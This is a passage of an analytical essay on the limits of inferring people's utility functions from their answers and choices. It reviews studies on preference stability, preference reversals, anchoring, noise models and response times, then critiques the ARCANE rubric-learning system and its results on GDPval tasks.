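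Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the survey. A rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years reaches 0.92 without any elicited weights. Compared with that rule, the new policy raises the transplant rate from 60.8 to 66.2 percent for patients from poor areas and from 56.2 to 59.5 percent for those who are hard to match, but gains about 0.1 fewer life years per heart. The 0.95 measures how well the policy maximises the fitted utility, not whether that utility describes what anyone wants.

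The sample may not be representative. Zilberstein and colleagues recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 participants held doctorates. The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit after an average of eight questions. If some of them quit because they found the policies too hard to compare, the study lost the people whose preferences were least likely to be complete.

Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two outcomes and another cares equally about both. If each person's weights sum to 1, the first outcome gets 75 percent of the total weight in the average. If the squares of each person's weights sum to 1 instead, it gets 71 percent. Both scales represent each person's preferences equally well, so people's answers don't determine which one is right.

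### When people can't rank their own lives

In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults about income, health and social relations, and let them say when they couldn't compare two lives. A respondent might have €1,800 a month and middling health and social relations. The first question asks whether she would choose her own life or an imaginary one with €900 a month, perfect health and perfect social relations. If she chooses the imaginary life, the next question lowers its income to €450. If she then prefers her own life, the next raises it to €675, and so on. After ten answers, the researchers know to within €2 what income, combined with perfect health and social relations, she would find exactly as good as the life she has. They use this *equivalent income* as a measure of her well-being.

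She can also answer "Don't know", which ends the questions. If she does so at €675, her equivalent income could be anywhere between €450 and €900.

Twenty-six percent of respondents answered "Don't know", most of them within the first four questions. They took longer to give this answer than other answers, and people in worse health, for whom the imaginary life was more remote, gave it more often. Burone and Decancq take this as evidence that the comparison was difficult, rather than that respondents were careless. But people who found the questions unclear also said "Don't know" more often, and confusion could also explain the longer response times. The question, in translation, asked which life the respondent would choose "without a doubt". Someone with a slight preference and some doubt could therefore correctly answer "Don't know" even though her preferences were complete.

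Anyone who wants to identify the worst-off people must decide what to do with these ranges. Burone and Decancq prove that any measure satisfying four conditions must be a weighted average of the lower and upper ends, although one of the conditions already assumes a constant trade-off between the two. Nothing in the survey determines the weights. They make a large difference to who falls in the bottom tenth:

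| Bottom tenth, judged by | Lower end | Midpoint | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who said "Don't know" | 65% | 32% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |

Of the people in the bottom tenth when ranked by the lower end of their equivalent-income range, only 42 percent stay there when ranked by the upper end, and 11 percent move to the top tenth. The lower end gives an equivalent income of zero to anyone who answers "Don't know" to the first question, however rich and healthy that person is, so using it is less cautious than it looks.

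Part of this reshuffling comes from the survey's design. The respondent who couldn't judge €675 might have been quite sure about €800 and €500, but nobody asked her, so her recorded range may be wider than her real one. Most comparisons between people don't depend on the choice, because the two ranges don't overlap for 88 percent of pairs.

The survey provides little evidence about transitivity, because each new question concerns an income that the earlier answers left open, so a respondent can't contradict herself. The only check came from a practice question. Fifty people preferred their own life to an imaginary one with the same income and perfect health and social relations, but then chose the imaginary life when it came with half that income. The researchers dropped them from the sample.

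### Asking the same question again

Neither survey shows whether people would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics listed in shuffled order so that participants wouldn't recognise the pairs.

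In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people, nearly everyone agreed on the answer to three of the repeated pairs. Participants gave their own usual answer to these more than 99 percent of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so between 86 and 88 percent of the time, so two answers by the same person to the same question differed about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

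People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They changed their minds mainly when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern for someone with a fixed utility function and some noise. Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference would produce it too. Unstable answers to close cases are therefore compatible with a stable U*.

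They also fitted a separate model to each session. Two single-session models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73 percent. This gap may understate how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because the same-person models used less data. Even for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, single-session models agreed on only 89 percent of pairs.

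Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. The upper figure is higher than it sounds, because someone who saw a pair six times and answered by coin toss would depart from her more frequent answer only 34 percent of the time on average.

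Models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The 153 participants who were least stable on both measures did more than waver over close cases. The relative importance they gave to the patients' characteristics shifted considerably from one session to the next. A model trained on one of these people's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than a model of someone in the most stable group, and its predictions usually got worse as the person answered more questions.

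Other participants began by considering several characteristics and came to rely more on the one that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues can't tell from choices alone whether these participants were getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide to their preferences, or working out what they thought, which would make the later ones better. The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

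### Preference reversals

Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences while answering. If so, different ways of asking might produce different preferences in a predictable direction, which random noise would not do.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between paired bets and to state a price for each bet. Each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a larger prize. In one pair from later experiments, the safe bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, and the long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. People often choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 subjects, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

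The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or some other flaw in the experiments caused the preference reversals. They controlled for these in 1979, and the reversals persisted.

If we take the prices at face value, the preferences are cyclic. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. She then prefers the safe bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 as good as the safe bet. Regret theory allows such cycles, and some economists used it to explain reversals. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this explanation by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum, such as $4. A person with cyclic preferences would take the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet. Only about 10 percent of reversals fitted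 this pattern. In roughly two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, and would rather have $4 than the bet they had priced at $5. The researchers' explanation was that stating a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes.

So reversals mostly undermine the assumption that choices and prices reveal the same ranking, rather than transitivity. A researcher who wants to estimate the person's U* must decide whether to rely on choices or prices, and a utility function fitted to either may look perfectly consistent.

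Other explanations are less radical. David Butler and Graham Loomes suggested in 2007 that people have only an imprecise idea of what a bet is worth, like the Dutch respondent's idea of the €675 life, and that the form of the question affects where in that range their answer falls. Plott argued that people discover stable preferences through practice. James Cox and Grether supported this in 1996 when they found that reversals became much less common after people priced bets in repeated auctions and saw the results, but few stakeholders get that kind of practice with transplant policies.

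### Coherent arbitrariness

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published evidence for constructed preferences in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to real purchases. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 among those in the bottom fifth.

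Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The authors called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. An irrelevant number influences how much people will pay, but their valuations of similar things are consistent with one another. In another experiment, students first considered listening to an unpleasant noise for either 10 or 50 cents. Those who had considered 50 cents later demanded about 50 percent more to listen, and both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

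Someone who saw only one student's answers would find nothing wrong with them. A person can therefore pass a revealed-preference test even if the overall level of her valuations is accidental.

Replications have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchoring was very weak for ordinary goods and absent for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied that this result was consistent with the original. A Swedish team asked students to value six consumer goods and found significant anchoring, though less among those who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined the available studies in 2021 and found a moderate effect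 on average. Anchoring therefore seems to be real but usually much weaker than the $16 and $56 suggest.

Anchoring can also affect surveys of well-being. The first imaginary life offered to a respondent has half her income, and Burone and Decancq warn that her later answers may be drawn towards that figure. They cite an experiment in which this happened. The bias would change her equivalent income even if she answered every question and never contradicted herself.

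An ordinal utility function is less exposed to this problem, since the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their digits were. But each student had the same anchor for both products, and the ranking could have changed if the anchor had been high for the trackball and low for the keyboard.

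## Why answers and choices do not reveal the true utility function

Suppose the manager does have a U*, and her preferences are complete, transitive, stable from week to week, and unaffected by anchors. Her assistant still can't write the function down. There are several separate obstacles, and more data would remove only some of them.

### What "no closed form" can mean

Masters and colleagues wrote that U* is typically unavailable "in explicit or closed form". For a finite set of drafts, the difficulty is learning the ranking, not finding a formula. Once the assistant knows the ranking, he can number the drafts from worst to best, and that list of numbers is an explicit utility function.

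He can also have a formula. Suppose B arrived first, A second and C third, and their utilities are 2, 3 and 1. If k is the order of arrival, then u(k) = −1.5k² + 5.5k − 2 gives exactly these utilities. But it also gives the fourth draft to arrive a utility of −4, whatever that draft contains. The formula was easy to find because the assistant already had the ranking of the first three drafts. He still lacks a ranking of the others, and the formula doesn't provide one.

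### How many questions a ranking takes

Ten drafts can be ranked without ties in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Each yes-or-no answer splits the remaining rankings into two groups, so 21 answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 rankings. In the worst case, the assistant therefore needs at least 22 answers to identify the true ranking. For 100 drafts, it needs at least 525.

He can get close to these limits by inserting each new draft into his current ranking, comparing it first with the middle draft, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

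| Drafts | Lower limit for a full ranking | Inserting one at a time, at most | Comparing every pair | Finding only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 525 | 573 | 4,950 | 99 |

Transitivity makes most of the pairwise questions unnecessary. But if the manager gives one wrong answer, the new draft goes into the wrong half of the ranking, and the assistant may never ask a question that exposes the mistake.

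A patient manager could rank 100 drafts, but not every possible draft. If a report has 20 optional sections, there are over a million ways to choose which to include, and ranking them all would take more than 19 million questions.

Assuming that more of a good thing is never worse may not reduce the number of questions needed to learn a stakeholder's preferences. Suppose the manager never minds an extra section, but the board allows only ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten sections from a list of 20, and none of these reports contains all the sections of another, so the assumption doesn't help to compare them. If each report is simply acceptable or unacceptable to her, any pattern of acceptable and unacceptable reports is possible. Learning the whole pattern takes 184,756 yes-or-no answers in the worst case, and this number nearly doubles with each section added to the list.

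Zilberstein and colleagues prove a related result for two people. Each person's utility is 0 or 1 and never falls when an outcome improves, and the task is to find an option with the highest total utility. In the worst case, any method that succeeds at least two thirds of the time needs a number of bits of communication that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. This result concerns the information needed to find that option, rather than the number of questions needed to learn one person's utility. It still implies a lower bound on questions, because an answer of "A", "B" or "too close to call" conveys less than two bits. But it gives only a rate of growth, so we can't calculate from it how many questions the six outcomes in their transplant study would have required.

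Assuming a linear utility reduces the problem to finding one weight per outcome. A well-chosen question can roughly halve the range of a weight, so ten questions can narrow it about a thousandfold. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, and only slowly with the precision required. This is why the participants needed only about 40 questions on average. In a simulation with six outcomes, 250 randomly chosen questions were not enough to determine the weights.

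A person's preferences may not fit any set of weights. Suppose the manager judges a draft by the lower of its scores for accuracy and tone. She prefers a draft with scores of (5, 5) to one with (9, 1) and to one with (1, 9). If the weight on accuracy is w and the weight on tone is 1 − w, the three drafts have utilities of 5, 1 + 8w and 9 − 8w. The last two average 5, so they can't both be below 5. A program that allows for errors will treat one of her answers as a slip. More questions may then determine the weights very precisely, even though no weighted sum describes her preferences.

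### From choice rates to utility differences

Even when the model has the right form, people make errors. In the same simulations, Zilberstein and colleagues aimed for an error of 0.05 in the estimated weights. When they added noise of up to 0.1 to the utility comparisons, their method's error could be several times larger than this target, though it stayed below 0.35.

The usual way to deal with errors is a *random utility model*. It assumes that, at the moment of choice, a random error is added to each draft's U* value, and the manager takes the draft with the higher total. The model's predictions depend on how the errors are distributed. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that two common choices are the Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model, and the normal distribution, which leads to the probit model.

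An error with a Gumbel distribution is at most t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). We write a for U*(A) and b for U*(B), and we assume that the two errors are independent.

1. The total for B is below t with probability exp(−e^(b−t)).
2. The total for A has probability density e^(a−t) exp(−e^(a−t)) at t.
3. Multiplying these gives the density for A having a total of t and winning: e^(a−t) exp(−(e^a + e^b)e^(−t)).
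4. Integrating over all t, with s = e^(−t), gives the probability that she chooses A: the integral of e^a exp(−(e^a + e^b)s) over positive s, which is e^a / (e^a + e^b).
5. Dividing top and bottom by e^a turns this into 1 / (1 + e^(−(a−b))).

This is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, and inverting it gives an estimate of the difference. If the manager chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, then a − b = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. If the error in the difference has a standard normal distribution instead, the same 73 percent implies a difference of 0.61.

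| She chooses A | Difference, logistic noise | Difference, standard normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |

Under logistic noise, the utility difference at 99 percent is 4.6 times the difference at 73 percent, while under normal noise it is 3.8 times. Because these ratios differ, changing the unit cannot make the columns match. The size of a utility difference therefore depends partly on the noise distribution the statistician assumes.

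Unlimited data could show whether logistic or normal noise is the better assumption, provided the noise is the same for every pair. If the manager chooses A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each, she should choose A over C 88 percent of the time under logistic noise and 89 percent under normal noise. Telling these apart would take thousands of repeated choices, more than any manager will make.

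Even then, the estimate would measure utility differences only relative to the noise. A manager with twice the utility differences and twice the noise chooses with the same probabilities. If she never makes an error, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the difference grows without limit as she repeats her choice, even if she only slightly prefers the option she chooses. Her ranking alone determines U* only up to an increasing transformation, and noisy choices seem to add a measure of how consistent she is.

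### Noise that varies from pair to pair

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give reasons to doubt that noise is equal across pairs. Using the phone plans from one of their examples, consider a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes of data a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Her bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| Second | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |
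| Third | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |

The first and second plans both save her $11.30 compared with the third. She can see almost at a glance that the first is better, but to see that the second is also better, she has to weigh a higher fee against cheaper data, and she will probably make more mistakes. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a comparison is easier when the difference in value is large relative to how much the options differ on their separate features. People who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to choose differently the second time on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest.

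Preference reversals may be compatible with a stable U*, because the same model explains them with a single underlying preference. When a bet is hard to compare with money, people tend to price it near the middle of the range on offer, which makes some bets look better in pricing than in direct choice. The model implies that reversals should disappear if people value bets in probabilities instead of dollars, and the overall pattern did disappear in Shubatt and Yang's experiments.

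If errors are symmetric, meaning that they are equally likely to favour either draft by a given amount, unequal noise doesn't change which draft the manager chooses more often from a pair. But it can mislead the assistant about pairs she has never compared. Let A be the precise but curt draft, B the friendly but sloppy one, and A− a copy of A with a few mistakes added:

| Pair | True difference | Standard deviation of the noise | She chooses A |
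|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 4 | 60% |
| A and A− | 0.5 | 1 | 69% |

An assistant who assumes equal noise will conclude that B is closer to A in utility than A− is, and so that the stakeholder prefers B to A−, when in fact she prefers A−. More choices from the same two pairs would make the assistant more confident in this wrong conclusion.

### When the majority choice is misleading

When noise is asymmetric, the manager's choices can be misleading even if she compares the same pair a thousand times. Suppose A seems better by 1 on 60 percent of days, and B seems better by 3 on the other 40 percent. She usually chooses A, but B has the higher average utility, because the average difference between A and B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the general result that, without an assumption about the shape of the noise, choice rates provide no information about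 which of two options has the higher utility.

They show that such noise can arise naturally. In their example, a person chooses between a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and a certain payment of 1. A sum m has utility m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 with the person's attitude to risk. The person takes the lottery only when α is above 1, which is 40 percent of the time, even though the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05.

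This conclusion depends on the scale. With utility m^α, a sum of 1 has utility 1 at every value of α. One could equally well rescale utility at each α so that the prize of 20 always has utility 1. The person's choices stay the same, but the certain payment now has the higher average, by about 0.05. Averaging over a person's moods requires a common unit, just as averaging over several people does. Calling the majority choice wrong therefore requires first explaining why the average in a particular unit is right.

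### What response times add

Response times offer a possible unit. Under Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' condition, A has the higher utility if the manager has chosen it at least as often as B within every time limit. This assumes that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference, so that a choice made within a given time corresponds to a difference above a given size. If the condition holds, differences above any size favour A at least as often as B, so the average difference can't favour B. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, her fastest choices are all for B, so the condition fails and the assistant draws no conclusion.

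When errors are symmetric, response times can also correct the mistaken inference about B and A−. Let m be the true difference between A and B. She chooses B when the momentary difference is below zero, which happens 40 percent of the time. By symmetry, the momentary difference is above 2m equally often. These cases make up two thirds of the 60 percent in which she chooses A, and they are her fastest choices of A. She therefore makes two thirds of her choices of A within the time she takes when the difference is exactly 2m. For A and A−, the corresponding share is 31/69, or about 45 percent.

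Suppose the time a stakeholder takes to choose between two options is 10 seconds divided by the momentary difference in their utility. She takes 5 seconds to choose A over B and 10 seconds to choose A over A−. The longer time means a smaller difference, so A− is closer to A than B is, and she prefers A− to B. In the 2021 published version of their article, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that their methods predict choices with remarkable accuracy.

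The comparison between pairs assumes that the same perceived difference always takes the same time to judge. Shubatt and Yang find that people also take longer over difficult trade-offs. If the manager needs an extra six seconds to compare a curt draft with a friendly one, the assistant will again conclude that she prefers B. The condition for a single pair is safer because a delay caused by the pair itself slows both choices.

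Response times are also useful when the noise has a known form. In a *drift-diffusion model*, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, each corresponding to an option. The simplest version gives the same choice rates as Bradley–Terry. Choice rates of 99 and 99.9 percent are hard to tell apart, but the average decision time is about a third shorter at 99.9 percent. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this relationship to learn from fewer comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model given only a new person's binary choices as examples can't always adapt to that person's utility, and that adding response times makes this possible. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives conditions under which choices and times together identify the true model,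 but only within a family of models the researcher has already specified.

### What the best-fitting function establishes

An assistant might skip modeling the noise and look for the utility function that best fits the manager's choices. With a finite set of drafts, some ranking always fits best, but several may tie. If she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, three rankings tie for best, each agreeing with two of her three choices. They fit best even though no U* could have produced this cycle without error.

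With purchases, a best fit may not exist at all. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, use an example that we can restate as two weeks of freelance help, each with a budget of $120:

| | Fact-checking rate | Copy-editing rate | She buys | Cost at the other week's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $20 | $10 | 4 hours and 4 hours | $120 |
| Week 2 | $10 | $20 | 2 hours and 5 hours | $90 |

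In week 1, she could have bought the week 2 combination and had $30 left, and in week 2 she could just have afforded the week 1 combination, so her purchases are inconsistent. But if she had bought one minute less fact-checking and two minutes more copy-editing in week 1, that combination would have cost $120.50 in week 2, more than she could spend, and the inconsistency would disappear.

Afriat's efficiency index gives the original purchases a perfect score of 1, because any cut in the budget, however small, removes the conflict. Another common index counts how many purchases one must discard to make the rest consistent. It detects the conflict, but it jumps from 1 to 0 when her week 1 purchase changes by a minute or two. Chen and colleagues prove that every index that tests for continuous and increasing utility functions either gives a perfect score to some inconsistent purchases or can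 jump after an arbitrarily small change in the purchases.

For the same reason, no function fits best here by Afriat's measure. Every continuous and increasing function implies that the manager wasted some money, but another always implies less waste. Most of the other standard measures have the same problem. A researcher can guarantee that a best fit exists by allowing only certain functions, such as expected utility with risk aversion, but it then exists because of that restriction, not because of the data.

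Chen and colleagues propose to keep only rankings that don't depend on finding the best function. They call one combination *robustly preferred* to another if, at or above some level of fit, every function ranks the first at least as high as the second. This relation is transitive but not necessarily complete, so an analyst may end up with an incomplete ranking for a person whose own ranking is complete. They applied the relation to supermarket purchases to find how much more of other drinks households would need to make up for a 25 percent cut in soda. Three measures of fit gave broadly similar answers, which is reassuring because the answer can in principle depend on the measure.

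If the manager were perfectly consistent, more purchases would narrow the set of utility functions that fit her choices. If she makes errors, more purchases will also bring more contradictions, and what the assistant infers from her choices will depend on what he counts as an error.

### Behaviour as goals plus a decision procedure

So far, the assistant has assumed that the manager tends to choose what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what he could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by her goals, represented by a function that scores actions, and a decision procedure that turns those goals into behaviour. The procedure includes all her biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so no further observation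 can help.

Several pairs of goals and procedures produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Goals | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| Accurate reports, above all | Usually chooses well, with some biases |
| The exact opposite of these | Does what the first procedure would do for the opposite goals |
| None, since everything scores zero | Follows a complete list of what to do in each situation |
| Doing whatever is on that list | Takes the action with the highest score |
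| Avoiding whatever is on that list | Takes the action with the lowest score |

Any goals could be hers, because any goals can be paired with a procedure that ignores them and follows the list. The observer can't protect himself by acting cautiously either, because whatever he does on her behalf, she might have goals for which the loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by assumption. It can be written with an extra number β, assumed to be positive, so that the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is β(U*(A) − U*(B)). We can't check this assumption from choices, because they determine only the product. If we reverse the sign of both β and U*, we get a manager who wants inaccurate drafts and tends to choose what she likes least, but who behaves just like the original one. Response times don't distinguish the two managers either,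 because they depend on the size of the difference and not its direction.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

The first part shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour. A short instruction to apply the procedure to the goals turns any fitting pair into her behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into "no goals, follow the list" or one of the other pairs built from the list. Each of these is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the goals and the procedure also takes only a few lines, so her real goals and their opposites are about equally complex.

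In the second part, which they present as a conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair is considerably longer because it also has to say which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. For example, it must specify how much an irrelevant number raises the price she offers for chocolates, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People disagree about such judgements, and some change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument.

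Critics focus on the second part. A reasonable pair may be complex, but that doesn't show it is more complex than the shortest program for her behaviour. If her brain works out what to do from what she wants, the shortest program might do so too. Critics also say the argument proves too much, because a physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet simplicity seems to be a good guide in physics.

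The usual answer to the comparison with physics is that physicists want to predict events, including those that would happen under other conditions. An observer who knows what the manager would do in every situation has nothing left to predict about her behaviour. Dividing that behaviour into goals and mistakes adds no predictions that could test the division. This answer seems right, but it doesn't address the first objection, and nobody knows the length of the shortest program for a person's behaviour.

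The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. An instruction to take the highest score is as long as an instruction to take the lowest, so the reversed pair may not be longer, despite its two extra reversals. Which version is shorter may depend on the programming language, and that is a poor basis for deciding whether the manager wants accurate reports.

Evidence about how her brain works might help, because the theorem concerns only behaviour and the pairs in the table describe different mechanisms. Looking up a list, for example, is a different process from weighing accuracy against tone. But someone would still have to decide which process in her brain counts as a goal and which as a bias.

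People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A few such assumptions might be sufficient, given enough data. It is hardly controversial to assume that the manager doesn't systematically choose what she likes least, but other assumptions are less obvious. If she keeps choosing the draft with the handsome cover, the assistant has to decide whether she likes handsome covers or whether they distract her from the text, and he can't settle this by observing more of her choices.

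## AI systems that act on an estimate of a stakeholder's utility

An assistant who can't determine the manager's utility function still has to send her a draft. AI developers likewise have to build systems without knowing stakeholders' true utility functions. Some build a system that asks one client questions and records what she seems to want. Others collect comparisons from many people and train a model to predict them.

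### A rubric in place of the utility function

ARCANE takes the first approach and divides the work between language models. A coordinating model asks the stakeholder a few questions about the task and then writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. Masters and colleagues call this model the manager, although it does the job of the assistant in our example. Worker models receive the rubric with their instructions and carry out the task. A verifier then gives the output y a score νⱼ between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the proxy utility is the weighted sum:

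û(y | x) = w₁ν₁ + … + wₘνₘ

One rubric for a healthcare financial report awards 20 of its 100 points if the revenue totals match the source, 10 for a professional tone and 5 for polished formatting. A short program can check the totals, while a language model judges the tone. If the workers make several attempts, the system delivers the one with the highest score. The stakeholder can read the rubric and change a weight without retraining anything, which she couldn't do with a neural network that only outputs a score.

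Because the scores are numbers, a rubric ranks every pair of drafts and never produces a cycle, which spares the workers contradictory instructions. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for methods that rule out intransitive preferences by construction. But the rubric also ranks drafts that the manager can't rank, and its scores don't show which rankings reflect a clear preference. A weighted sum of accuracy and tone also misrepresents a manager who judges each draft by the lower of the two. The coordinator could avoid this by adding "both accurate and friendly" as a separate criterion, if it learns that she judges this way.

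### When a proxy is good enough

Masters and colleagues call a system functionally aligned if the proxy û is *order-equivalent* to U*, meaning that for any two outputs the system might produce on a task, û(y₁ | x) > û(y₂ | x) exactly when U*(y₁ | x) > U*(y₂ | x). This definition suits an ordinal U* because it requires only that the two rankings match.

They add that optimizing such a proxy gives the same result as optimizing U*. That is true if the workers can reliably produce whichever output ranks highest. But if one way of working always yields B and another yields A or C with equal chance, the ranking of the three outputs doesn't determine which way of working is better.

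Their second measure of success is the *utility gap*, the average of (U* − û)², and they describe reducing it as the fundamental goal of alignment research. The gap isn't an ordinal notion, and it can favor the wrong proxy:

| | A | B | C | Ranks the drafts correctly? | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U* | 3 | 2 | 0 | | |
| First proxy | 30 | 20 | 0 | Yes | 351 |
| Second proxy | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0 | No | 0.2 |
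| Third proxy | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | Yes | 1.2 |

The first proxy's gap is (27² + 18² + 0²)/3 = 351, although anyone who follows it will deliver A, the manager's favorite. The second proxy has a tiny gap, but anyone who follows it will deliver B. Putting every function on the same scale would fix this problem for the first proxy but not in general, because the third proxy already agrees with U* about the best and worst drafts and its gap is still six times that of the second. Counting the pairs of drafts that a proxy ranks wrongly would avoid the problem.

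The coordinator's training objective also averages U* over tasks. Like averaging over several people, this requires a common scale, which ordinal utilities don't provide.

Masters and colleagues also prove a calibration theorem, which covers feedback in the form of ratings, pairwise comparisons or picks from a list. It has three assumptions:

- *Coverage*: the outputs used in training come from the same source as those that the model will later score.
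- *Realizability*: some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target exactly. With pairwise feedback, the target is the probability that the stakeholder prefers one output to the other.
- *Strict properness*: the expected loss is lowest only when the prediction equals the target.

Under these assumptions, any scoring model that minimizes the expected loss ranks the outputs as U* does. No prediction has a lower expected loss than the target (third assumption), and the model can match the target (second assumption), so a model that minimizes the loss must match it.

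For pairwise feedback, however, the target is a logistic function of the difference in U*. The theorem therefore assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which requires differences in U* to be meaningful. It also concerns the expected loss, which can't be known without unlimited data. The theorem doesn't apply to the coordinator, which first learns by imitating example conversations and rubrics. The coordinator then writes four rubrics for each training task, a worker produces an output under each, and training makes the coordinator more likely to write the rubrics that led to better outputs. Asking one question lowers the reward by roughly 18 percent, and asking ten lowers it by roughly 60 percent, so the coordinator has a strong incentive to guess.

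### Results on 44 tasks

Masters and colleagues used 219 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. They trained the coordinator, a small open model, on 175 tasks and tested it on the other 44. GPT-5, a much stronger model, carried out the tasks. Experts had written a reference rubric for every task, and the scores below are average scores on those rubrics.

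| Rubric given to the worker | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Learned by imitation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Learned by imitation, then reinforcement | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The expert's own | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight attempts, the best learned rubrics closed about 70 percent of the gap between using no rubric and using the expert's rubric. Without a rubric, the system chose among the attempts by its own judgment and did no better than with one attempt. Reinforcement did significantly better than imitation in the statistical sense, but the effect was uneven, with better results on 22 tasks and worse results on 19.

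It is unclear what the last column measures. An appendix defines it as the highest true score among the attempts, which would show how good an attempt the worker can produce under a rubric, but not whether scoring with the rubric would identify that attempt as the best. The first row suggests that Masters and colleagues didn't calculate every figure this way, because the best of eight varied attempts should normally beat a single attempt.

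A separate test compares the rankings directly. It adds up the outputs' true scores in the rubric's order, giving lower places less weight, and divides by the same sum for the correct order. Rubrics written without a conversation scored 0.80, those learned by imitation 0.81, and those improved by reinforcement 0.87. The measure is lenient, since ranking eight outputs exactly backwards would also give 0.87 if their true scores were evenly spaced from 0.45 to 0.80. Reinforcement reduced the number of swaps among the top outputs only from 2.20 to 2.13 per task.

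A bigger problem is that the expert's rubric stands in for U* throughout, and during training a language model plays the stakeholder, giving answers that fit the rubric. This simulated stakeholder's preferences are complete, transitive and stable, and they are already written down as a weighted sum, so none of the usual reasons why U* is unavailable apply. The experiment shows that a model can partly reconstruct a written checklist from a task description and a short conversation. Testing whether it can recover a hidden utility would require real people to rank the outputs themselves.

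### Rewards learned from many people

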